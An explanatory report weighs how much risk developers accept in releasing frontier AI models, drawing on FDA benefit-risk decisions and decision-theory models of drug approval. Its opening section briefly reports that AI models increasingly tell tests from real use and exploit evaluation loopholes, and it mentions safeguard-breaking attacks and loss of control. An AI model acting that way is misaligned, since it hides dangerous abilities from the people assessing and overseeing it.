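# How much risk to accept in releasing frontier AI, given the size of the benefits and the severity of the harms

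## What a release decision accepts

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, program computers, read images and answer scientific questions, whereas a narrow one does a single job, such as playing chess. Each time a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI finishes a frontier model, it has to decide whether to let other people use it, and on what terms. That means weighing the benefits to a great many users against some chance of serious harm, part of which would fall on people who never use the model.

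As the technology advances, a model can stop counting as frontier AI within a year, under either of two recent definitions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, uses the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) defines it more broadly, to include leading models in specialised fields, robots, and AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. This broader definition sets no fixed threshold of computing power.

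Releasing a model means making it available outside the team that built it. The most limited release gives access to a few vetted users. In the most open, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download, run and alter the model. A model that stays inside the company may still be used there. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make that choice.

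### Why neither answer is free

No test can show that a model is harmless. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Safeguards also fail. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which entrants made over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Developers cannot simply remove the dangerous abilities either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, points out that the biological skill that speeds up drug discovery could also make a biological weapon easier to build.

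Whoever releases a frontier model accepts some chance of harm, and several companies have done so knowingly. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The developers added safeguards and released the models anyway. Failing to rule out such help is weak evidence that the models would provide it, but these companies still accepted whatever risk the safeguards left.

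Refusing to release a model also means forgoing its benefits. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the same report, and doctors, researchers and teachers already get useful work out of them. Some of the benefits are protective. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that helps security researchers find unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. A developer that withheld every model able to find such flaws would keep those models from attackers, but also from the people who patch the software.

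A release decision can be wrong in two ways. A false approval lets through a product that does net harm. For example, a company releases a model, a criminal gang uses it to shut down a power grid, and the damage exceeds everything the users gained. A false refusal keeps back a product that would have done net good, such as a model that would have sped up the search for new antibiotics and been of little use to attackers. Given the same evidence, a stricter standard produces fewer false approvals but more false refusals. Better evidence can reduce both, but it arrives slowly, and waiting for it is also a decision. Policymakers face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and delaying can leave society exposed.

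### Risk, and the part of it that a release adds

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack that kills 5,000 people amounts to five expected deaths a year. Ziosi and colleagues prefer this definition, which comes from the international guide for safety standards, to the broader one in general business standards. The broader definition counts any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives as risk, including good effects. The narrow one suits a release decision better because it separates harms from benefits.

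Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of an open model that only reproduces abilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere, which adds very little risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk and to ask whether a model poses risks beyond those society already knows from sources such as search engines. The increase has to be measured in absolute terms because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

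The risk that a release adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the yearly likelihood of some attack is 1.0% in a world with no AI, 2.0% with the models already on the market, and 2.2% after one more release. The new model adds 1.2 percentage points against the first baseline and 0.2 against the second. Developers have used both kinds of baseline and others; Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and its competitors' models. When open weights are compared with restricted access, the baseline is the restricted release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) warns against assuming that this alternative is safe, since its safeguards can fail as well.

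A baseline that moves with the market can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each raise the likelihood of an attack by a tenth, every one of them looks minor, but together they multiply the likelihood by 2.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the practice as a slippery slope for this reason, and the Frontier Model Forum calls the result "risk creep". A baseline frozen at some past year avoids the creep, but it can hold back a careful developer while careless ones go ahead, and it ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI. A developer can assess what its own release changes by comparing it with the world as it stands, but assessing how much risk society now carries from AI altogether requires a fixed starting point.

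The subtraction hardly works for the harm of people losing control of an AI system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the historical frequency of an event without language models and then estimates what the models add, but this harm has no frequency without AI to start from.

### Tolerances and thresholds

Risk tolerance is the most risk a decision-maker will accept for a given benefit. A developer might accept one chance in a million per year of a disaster for a model that helps hospitals recognise strokes, but only a tenth of that risk for a model that writes advertising copy. A statement of risk tolerance is therefore incomplete without the benefit.

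A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, written down in advance as a likelihood and a severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Setting the threshold early matters because a company with a finished model and competitors close behind has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable.

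Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or stop a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company did not release publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually first test whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm and, if it does, judge whether the safeguards make release acceptable.

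Developers use a model's ability as a proxy for risk. They can test whether it gives correct answers about a pathogen, but they have no long record of how often someone would act on those answers or how many people would die. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often leave out context, such as who is trying to attack whom, and that safeguards are hard to justify when nothing ties them to a concrete accident. Even so, a capability threshold implies a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concluded that each capability threshold in one developer's policy worked as an implicit tolerance, but gave the policy only 4% for setting one. The policy ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase, so readers could not tell how much risk the company accepted.

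### Two things called severity

The word "severity" has two meanings in these discussions. A severe condition, one that leaves the beneficiary badly off without the product, is a reason to accept more risk, while the possibility of severe harm from the product is a reason to accept less. A cancer drug and a vaccine show the difference. The figures that follow are invented.

Suppose a tumour will kill 800 of 1,000 patients within a year. A drug cuts the cancer deaths to 600, but its side effects kill another 20. That leaves 180 more people alive, and most patients in that position would want the drug even though it kills one in fifty of those who take it. Now suppose an infection would kill ten of a million healthy children, and a vaccine prevents all ten deaths but causes 20. Nobody should approve the vaccine, although its death rate, one in 50,000, is a thousand times lower than the drug's.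 The acceptable risk depends on the outlook of the people who receive the product, not on how bad the disease is for those who catch it, and a healthy child's outlook is very good. The worse the outlook, the more risk it is reasonable to accept, especially where there is an unmet need, meaning a serious problem with no adequate alternative.

For the same recipients, the worse the harm, the lower the likelihood that anyone should tolerate. If the vaccine caused a day of fever instead of death, one case in 50,000 would trouble no one, and many parents would accept one in five. Doctors would keep prescribing the drug if nearly every patient lost their hair, but if it stopped the heart of one patient in four, it would kill 250 patients for every 200 it saved.

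When drug regulators decide whether to approve a product, they weigh both the severity of the disease it treats and the severity of the harm it might cause. People arguing about AI tend not to distinguish the two. "The stakes are severe" can be a reason to release a model quickly, because people are dying of diseases it might help cure, or a reason to hold it back, because it might help someone start an epidemic. The statement doesn't help with a release decision unless the speaker says which severity they mean.

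### The problem with a general-purpose model

Most of the benefit that users get from a general-purpose model is diffuse, meaning that it is small for each person and spread over very many people. If a new release saved each of those 700 million weekly users one minute a week, it would save nearly 12 million hours a week in total, but hardly anyone would notice the difference. Some gains would be larger and more concentrated, such as when a researcher uses the model to find a treatment for a fatal disease. But the typical user, like the healthy child and unlike the cancer patient, has a tolerable life without the product.

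The worst harms that developers and governments fear are a biological attack by people who could not have built the weapon unaided, a cyberattack that disables several essential services at once, and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The British government's register of national risks, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Forum adds that such harms may come without adequate warning and may be irreversible once they begin.

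The likelihood of a catastrophe from frontier AI is disputed. The World Internet Conference finds that crime, false information and failures in critical systems already do real damage, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that its contributors differ on how severe the risks may become. Whoever decides on a release must therefore weigh benefits that people can measure soon afterward against a harm that nobody has yet observed and that might be irreversible.

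The harm would also fall on the wrong people by the standards of medicine. The patient who takes the cancer drug gets both its benefit and its side effects, and has agreed to both. Someone who dies in a man-made epidemic may never have used an AI model, and will not have been asked to accept the risk. Developers receive the revenue from a release but, as Bengio and colleagues note, bear only some of the potential harm from the risks they create. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, holds that the final judgement on acceptable trade-offs needs public debate and cannot rest with developers alone. The question is therefore how much risk of a rare, grave and possibly permanent harm to strangers anyone may accept in exchange for benefits that are very large in total but mostly small for each person.

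The decision-maker first establishes who would benefit and how badly off they are without the model, then estimates the benefit and marginal risk of the release and accounts for irreversible harm. The decision-maker then compares the result with a limit set in advance and checks it against the law and the company's policy. If the risk is too high, the developer either adds safeguards and estimates again or does not release the model. If the risk is acceptable, the developer chooses a form of release and states what would make it withdraw the model.

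## How drug regulators weigh benefit against risk

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective for a stated use. Every drug can harm someone, so "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA explains how it decides this most fully in its current guidance for companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (October 2023). The guidance describes a benefit-risk assessment as an informed judgement on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, given the uncertainties about both. Each judgement covers a single use, so the FDA can approve a drug for one disease and reject it for another.

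### The framework, row by row

In 2012, Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured framework for weighing benefit against risk, without changing the criteria for approval. Reviewers fill in a table with four rows: the condition, the current treatments, the benefit, and the risk along with how to manage it. For each row, they record the evidence and its gaps in one column and their conclusions in the other. They then write an overall conclusion that draws on all four rows.

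The case of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, shows what goes into each row. The FDA approved it in November 2004. In February 2005 the manufacturers stopped selling it because two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills and usually disables the survivors. A third case was soon found in a patient who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease. The table did not exist yet, but the FDA faced the same questions when it had to decide whether to let natalizumab back on the market.

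The first row, analysis of condition, describes how the disease progresses without the new drug, how much it limits daily life and whether it is fatal. Multiple sclerosis usually begins in early adulthood, and its repeated attacks can cause permanent disability.

The second row, current treatment options, covers approved drugs, drugs that doctors prescribe outside their approved uses, and non-drug treatments. Reviewers look for patients for whom none of these works. In 2006 the main alternatives to natalizumab, such as interferon beta, prevented only about a third of attacks, and some patients could not tolerate them.

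In the benefit row, reviewers ask whether the trials measured something that matters to patients, how large the effect was and how precisely the trials estimated it. They also look at how the effect varies between patients, since a few may do very well even when the average gain is modest. *A Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Natalizumab for Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* (Polman et al., 2006) followed 942 patients for two years. Lasting disability worsened in 29% of those on placebo and 17% of those on the drug, or 120 fewer patients in every 1,000.

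The risk row covers the severity, likelihood and reversibility of each harm, and whether doctors can predict or prevent it. Reviewers also consider how many people took the drug in trials, because small trials miss rare harms. If a harm affects a proportion *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore cannot rule out a risk just below one in 1,000. *Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Yousry et al., 2006) examined 3,116 trial patients and put the risk of PML at about one in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. The estimate rested on only three cases, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

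On those figures, roughly 120 patients taking natalizumab avoided a lasting decline for each one who developed PML. In June 2006 the FDA let the drug return to the market, but restricted it mainly to patients for whom other treatments had failed. It also required every prescriber, infusion centre and patient to enrol in a monitoring programme.

The risk turned out to be higher than first estimated. In *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (2012), Bloomgren and colleagues counted 212 cases of PML among 99,571 patients, or about two per 1,000. They found that the risk was below 0.1 per 1,000 for patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML, and about 11 per 1,000 for patients who had the antibodies, had previously taken immunosuppressants and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. A blood test could now identify many of the patients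 for whom the drug was a poor choice.

The FDA has no formula for combining the rows, and it calls the result a qualitative and subjective judgement. It accepts calculations and surveys of patients' preferences, which inform the decision but do not determine it.

### Severe diseases and healthy people

According to the FDA, greater risk may be acceptable when patients have no other therapy or when existing ones leave an important need unmet. The agency also accepts more uncertainty in those cases, which is different from accepting a higher known risk. Doctors may prescribe a chemotherapy drug knowing exactly how often it damages the heart, while the rate of liver damage from a new gene therapy may be unknown.

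Regulators accept some uncertainty about a drug because waiting for more evidence can harm patients. If a disease kills a third of its patients every year, more than half of today's patients will die during two more years of trials. Someone with mild hay fever and several other drugs to choose from loses little in that time. A rare disease may have too few patients for a large trial, so the FDA may accept a smaller one. The FDA still requires substantial evidence that the drug works, however severe the disease.

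The agency is less tolerant of risk in preventive medicines, because most of the healthy people who take them would never have caught the disease. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, shows how strict this standard can become. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

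By July 1999 infants had received an estimated 1.5 million doses of the rotavirus vaccine, and doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001) later estimated that the vaccine had caused one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

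Rotavirus put more than 50,000 American children in hospital each year, about one in 80 of those born, but killed only a few dozen. The vaccine would have prevented dozens of hospital stays for each blockage it caused, so a simple count of hospital stays would have favoured keeping it. Dropping it makes sense if harming a healthy infant counts for much more than failing to prevent an illness, or if a safer vaccine is close. The next rotavirus vaccine reached American infants in 2006, after a trial of nearly 70,000 children.

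The case for the vaccine was far stronger in poor countries. Parashar and colleagues estimated in *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (2003) that rotavirus killed about one child in 293 worldwide before the age of five, with nearly all the deaths in poor countries. Even if the higher estimate of the vaccine's risk was right, every blockage was fatal, and the vaccine prevented only half the deaths from rotavirus, it would still have saved about eight children for each one it killed. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine from those countries too, which for them was a false refusal.

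### Patients who would take the risk, and people who never take the drug

The FDA judges a drug by its effect on the whole population that would use it, and may refuse one that some patients would knowingly take. Suppose a hypothetical drug greatly helps 50 of 1,000 patients, gives the others almost no benefit, and destroys the kidneys of 100. If no test can identify the 50, approving the drug would destroy two patients' kidneys for every patient it helped. If a test could identify them, the agency could approve the drug only for them.

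The FDA will not approve a drug that it expects to do more harm than good overall, though it collects evidence on what patients want and gives weight to benefits they say matter to them. One objection is that adults who understand these odds should be free to accept them. The FDA's position is strongest when patients have other options and cannot tell whether they would be among those who benefit. It is weaker for a dying patient with no other options, for whom a one-in-twenty chance of benefit may be worth a ruined kidney. Such patients can sometimes obtain an unapproved drug outside a trial through the agency's expanded access program.

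A drug can also harm people who were not prescribed it. For opioid painkillers, the FDA counts the risks of misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose "for both patients and others", and Congress recognised in 2018 that the agency is allowed to do this. The FDA also considers the spread of disease when it reviews vaccines and treatments for infections.

In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo Pharmaceuticals to stop selling Opana ER, an opioid painkiller. The company had reformulated the tablets to make them harder to crush and snort, but people had begun to inject the drug instead, and shared needles had spread HIV and hepatitis C. Endo agreed the following month, so patients who had taken the tablets as directed lost a treatment because of the harm to people who misused it.

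### Approving a drug before the proof is complete

The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. The company instead shows an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial, and if that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Patients get drugs years earlier this way, but some will take drugs that do not work.

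When a drug has a known danger, the FDA can restrict its use through a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy", which may limit who prescribes the drug and where patients receive it, and may require certain tests. Under the natalizumab programme, staff use a checklist to look for signs of PML before each infusion. These programmes keep drugs available that would otherwise be too dangerous, but they mean extra work for clinics and longer journeys for some patients.

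Two products that had received accelerated approval ran into trouble in 2025. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them in early adulthood. A single infusion of a modified virus delivers a shortened gene for the muscle protein they lack. According to BioSpace's *Sarepta could be ‘potential turnaround story’ with catalysts lined up into 2027*, the FDA first approved it in 2023 for boys aged four and five, on evidence that their muscles had produced the shortened protein. In a randomised trial of 125 boys, those who received it did not do significantly better after a year on the main measure of movement than those who did not. In June 2024 a senior official overruled the agency's reviewers and widened the approval to patients aged four and over, with full approval for those who could walk and accelerated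 approval for those who could not.

About 900 patients had received Elevidys by mid-2025. BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reports that one boy died of liver failure in March 2025 and another patient died in June, also after liver damage. Neither could walk, and the manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, stopped supplying the drug to patients who couldn't. In July Sarepta gave in to an FDA request to halt all American shipments, but within a week the agency recommended resuming them for patients who could walk. In November the FDA (2025) withdrew approval for patients who couldn't walk and required a study of liver damage in 200 patients. It also advised weekly liver tests for at least three months after treatment.

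The patients who lost access had more advanced disease, so on severity alone the FDA should have tolerated more risk for them. But severity justifies risk only where there is reason to expect a benefit, and the randomised evidence came from boys who could walk. Both deaths were among boys who could not walk. These boys tend to be older and heavier, so they receive more of the virus.

Later results have been encouraging but hard to interpret. In January 2026 Sarepta reported that after three years the disease had progressed about 70% more slowly on two movement tests than in patients outside the trial. It used outside patients because the boys on placebo had switched to Elevidys after the first year. Sarepta has also begun giving about 25 patients who cannot walk a drug that suppresses the immune system before the infusion, to protect their livers, and expects the first full results in early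 2027 (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026).

### Ixchiq and the numbers behind a suspension

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne infection that causes fever and severe joint pain. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in November 2023 because recipients produced antibodies, although no trial had shown that it prevented illness. The vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, and the FDA reported that 1.6% of recipients in trials had a severe reaction resembling the disease, compared with none of those given a placebo.

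By August 2025 about 51,000 people had received Ixchiq, and the FDA had reports of 32 with serious adverse events, including 21 who went to hospital and three who died. Tests found the vaccine virus in one of those who died. On 6 August the agency approved a new label that advised against the vaccine for most American travellers. Sixteen days later it suspended the licence. In its letter to Valneva, the manufacturer, the FDA (2025) cited four further reports, including one about a 55-year-old man with signs of a brain infection or inflammation. He was the seventh person under 65 with a serious report, which the agency took as further evidence that the risk was not limited to older people.

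Vinayak Prasad, then head of the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, gave the calculation behind the decision in *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6*. His analysts considered travellers to an outbreak like the one in 2025 on La Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, and assumed that the vaccine was 97% effective. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last column is calculated from the reports the agency had received, 7 among 32,949 people under 65 and 25 among 18,445 older people.

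| Age and length of stay | Hospital stays prevented per 100,000 doses | Serious events assumed | Serious events reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–64, up to four weeks | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 and over, up to four weeks | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| 12–64, six months | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 and over, six months | 220 | 250 | 136 |

At the assumed rates, the vaccine does more harm than good in every row. At the reported rates, it still does more harm than good for short trips, but not for six-month stays. Prasad does not explain why the assumed rates are so much higher, though he notes that doctors and patients report only some of the events that occur. If they had reported fewer than about half of the events in younger adults, or three-fifths of those in older ones, the vaccine would do more harm than good for six-month stays too. The same would be true if the vaccine were much less effective than 97%,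 and nobody had measured its effectiveness. The case against giving Ixchiq to ordinary tourists is therefore strong, but the case against giving it to someone spending months in an epidemic depends on numbers the FDA did not have.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also weighs benefits against risks, and advises the European Commission, which grants the licence. Under its nearest equivalent to accelerated approval, the conditional authorisation, a company must apply for renewal every year. The EMA and the FDA can still disagree on similar evidence. In July 2025 the EMA's experts recommended refusing Elevidys because the randomised trial had not shown an effect on movement. That month the EMA also lifted a temporary restriction on giving Ixchiq to people over 65. It still considered the vaccine worthwhile for them because the disease is especially dangerous at that age, according to Boursorama's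 *Chikungunya*, a report from the news agency AFP. France continued to advise older people against the vaccine. AFP also linked the American suspension of Ixchiq to the Trump administration's growing scepticism about vaccines.

In January 2026 the FDA stopped further US trials of the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq while it investigated a new case abroad, and Valneva withdrew its licence application (Valneva, 2026). The patient was a younger adult who had received three vaccines together, and epocrates' *Chikungunya vaccine to be withdrawn from U.S. market amid new safety concerns* (2026) reported that the cause remained undetermined. Evidence of whether the vaccine works may now come from Brazil. RTTNews' *Valneva Reports Five-Year Antibody Persistence For Chikungunya Vaccine IXCHIQ* (2026) reported that a campaign there had vaccinated nearly 80,000 adults.

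### Late trials and slow withdrawals

Critics of accelerated approval say companies are slow to supply the proof they promised and the FDA is slow to act when they don't supply it. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department found unfinished confirmatory trials for 104 of 278 accelerated approvals. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had missed its original completion date. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), examined 46 uses of cancer drugs more than five years after approval. Confirmatory trials had shown that the drugs helped patients live longer or better in 20 of these uses, but the FDA had fully approved 29.

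Withdrawing a drug can take years, even after it has failed a trial. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, so the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that a company may usually keep selling a product during such proceedings. Suspension takes effect at once but has been rare. The FDA used it against Valneva's vaccine Ixchiq a day after the company declined to stop distribution.

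Defenders reply that a drug may work even if its confirmatory trial is late. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and in a rare disease there may be few patients to recruit. Requiring full proof before approval would also keep effective drugs from people who cannot wait. In December 2022, Congress addressed part of the complaint by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval. Companies must also now report progress every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Liu and colleagues found that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6 for cancer drugs.

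These arguments now apply to two more of Sarepta's drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, which the FDA approved in 2019 and 2021. BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs* reports that their confirmatory trial found no significant improvement in movement in November 2025, and that Sarepta applied for full approval anyway. Sarepta cites data from ordinary medical use, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think these data show that the drugs help patients keep walking and stay out of hospital. Such data can make a drug look more effective than it is if healthier patients are more likely to receive it, which is why the FDA asked for a randomised trial. Both drugs remain on sale, and the agency expects to decide by 28 February 2027.

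## Calculating how much more risk a severe disease justifies

The FDA accepts more risk when a disease is severe, but it has no formula for how much more. The simplest formula from decision theory uses only three numbers: the probability *p* that a product works, the net benefit *B* to a patient if it does, and the harm *H* to a patient if it does not. *B* and *H* must be in the same unit, such as months of healthy life.

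### The simplest rule

Approving the product gives each patient an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. Refusing it leaves patients where they were, which counts as zero. Approval is therefore the better choice when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or, after rearranging, when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the benefit equals the harm, the product has to be more likely to work than not. The bar falls as the benefit grows:

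| Benefit if the product works | Probability of working that approval requires |
|---|---|
| *H*/10 | 91% |
| *H* | 50% |
| 3*H* | 25% |
| 10*H* | 9% |
| 99*H* | 1% |

Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of working, and if it fails, its side effects take away one month of healthy life. For a dying patient who would gain ten months if it worked, the expected benefit is one month and the expected harm is 0.9 months, so the drug is just worth taking. For someone with a milder illness who would gain only one month, the expected harm is the same but the expected benefit is 0.1 months, so the drug is not worth taking.

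Severity matters here only if it changes *B* or *H*. A drug can do more good when the disease is severe, but one that would give a dying patient one extra month should face the same 50% bar as the drug for the milder illness. Severity can also reduce the harm, since a side effect that appears after 20 years matters little to a patient with one year to live.

The rule gives a month lost to side effects the same weight as a month lost to an untreated disease. Someone who thinks it is worse to injure patients than to fail to help them can give *H* more weight. Doubling *H* raises the threshold in the 10*H* case from 9% to 17%. The rule also assumes that the regulator must decide now, but it can usually ask for another trial.

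### From a probability to a trial result

Regulators see only the result of a trial, not *p* itself, and chance can push that result in either direction. Statisticians turn the difference between the patients on the drug and those on placebo into a score, which averages zero if the drug does nothing and more than zero if it works. A higher cut-off for approval screens out more useless drugs that scored well by chance, but it also rejects more drugs that work.

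By convention, the cut-off gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. This false-approval rate differs from the share of approved drugs that don't work, which also depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose companies test 200 drugs, 100 of which work, and the trials detect 80% of those that work. Then 80 effective drugs and two or three ineffective ones pass. If only ten of the 200 worked, eight effective drugs and about five ineffective ones would pass, so more than a third of the approvals would be mistakes.

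In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated which false-approval rate would do patients the least harm. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which means assigning a probability to each possible state of the world, calculating the expected harm of each choice, and picking the choice with the least. They counted only damage to health as harm.

Their model has four costs, two of which arise after the trial. If *N* patients have the disease, approving an ineffective drug costs *NH* and rejecting an effective one costs *NB*. The other two arise during the trial and grow with the number of patients in each arm, *n*. If the drug is ineffective, the *n* patients who take it suffer its side effects, at a cost of *nH*. If it is effective, a larger trial makes everyone with the disease wait longer. In the model, this cost is 0.004% of *NB* for each additional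 patient per arm, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm costs 4% as much as rejecting the drug.

Montazerhodjat and Lo gave the drug an even chance of working before the trial. If α is the false-approval rate and β is the chance of rejecting a drug that works, the expected cost is

½(*NHα* + *nH*) + ½(*NBβ* + 0.00004 *nNB*)

A computer can then search for the trial size and cut-off that make this sum as small as possible. A larger trial makes both kinds of mistake less likely but raises both costs of testing. At a given trial size, lowering the cut-off reduces β and raises α.

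Lowering the cut-off slightly lets in a few more drugs with borderline scores, which helps patients as long as those drugs have a better than *H*/(*H* + *B*) chance of working. The best cut-off is therefore the score at which the probability of working, given the trial result, equals *H*/(*H* + *B*), the same threshold as in the simple rule.

If a drug has an even chance of working before a trial that detects 80% of effective drugs, and it only just passes at the conventional 2.5% threshold, its chance of working rises to about 83%. By the same reasoning, requiring an 83% chance makes sense if wrongly approving a drug does nearly five times as much harm to a patient as wrongly rejecting it.

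### The results for different diseases

To estimate *B* and *H*, Montazerhodjat and Lo used American data from 2010 that score ill health from 0 (none) to 1 (death). Mild anaemia scores 0.005, and the last phase of cancer without medication scores 0.519. They added a disease's deaths to its years lived with disability, weighted by these scores, and divided the sum by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They used the result, the average severity per patient, as *B*. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used as *H* for every disease.

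The *H*/(*H* + *B*) column below follows from the rounded values of *B* and *H*, and the other figures are from the model.

| Disease | *B* | American patients | *H*/(*H* + *B*) | Patients per arm | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 9% | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 12.5% | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 185,000 | 21% | 1,633 | 8.1% |
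| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 58% | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, the benefit is almost exactly ten times the harm. Prostate cancer scores far lower than cirrhosis because the data reflect the treatments patients already have, and those for prostate cancer are much better. The model therefore reflects unmet need as well as severity. The best rate was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

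The model accepts a false-approval rate of 27.9% because a stricter cut-off would reject more effective drugs. Imagine 100 effective and 100 ineffective drugs for pancreatic cancer, each tested on 1,027 patients per arm. With the 2.5% cut-off, the regulator would approve two or three of the ineffective drugs and reject 19 of the effective ones. With the model's cut-off, it would approve 28 of the ineffective drugs and reject only one effective drug. At the model's values for *B* and *H*, the mistakes under the 2.5% cut-off do almost five times as much damage as those under the model's cut-off. With about 2,260 patients per arm, the regulator could keep the 2.5% cut-off and still reject only one effective drug, but patients with pancreatic cancer have little time to wait for larger trials.

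### How far to trust the numbers

The weakest part of the 2015 model is its value for *B*, which equals the whole burden of the disease, as if an effective drug would remove all of it. Few cancer drugs come close to doing that. If a drug for pancreatic cancer relieved a tenth of the burden, *B* would be about the same as *H*, the bar would rise to 50%, and the model's best false-approval rate would fall from 27.9% to between 3% and 4%. The result for pancreatic cancer therefore supports leniency towards drugs that might transform the disease, but offers little support for leniency towards drugs that might add a few weeks of life.

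A 2017 version of the model, for 23 late-stage cancers, estimates the benefit more realistically. It assumes that an effective drug extends a patient's remaining life by 30%, up to a limit of two and a half years, and that an ineffective one shortens life by two months on average and makes patients' health worse. It also assumes that each drug has only a 35% chance of working, based on the record of earlier cancer drugs. The best false-approval rate was still above 2.5% for every cancer, at 47.9% for brain cancer, 26.6% for pancreatic cancer and 17.6% for breast cancer. The 2015 model's rate for breast cancer was 1.35%, but that model covered patients at all stages, most of whom have a much better outlook.

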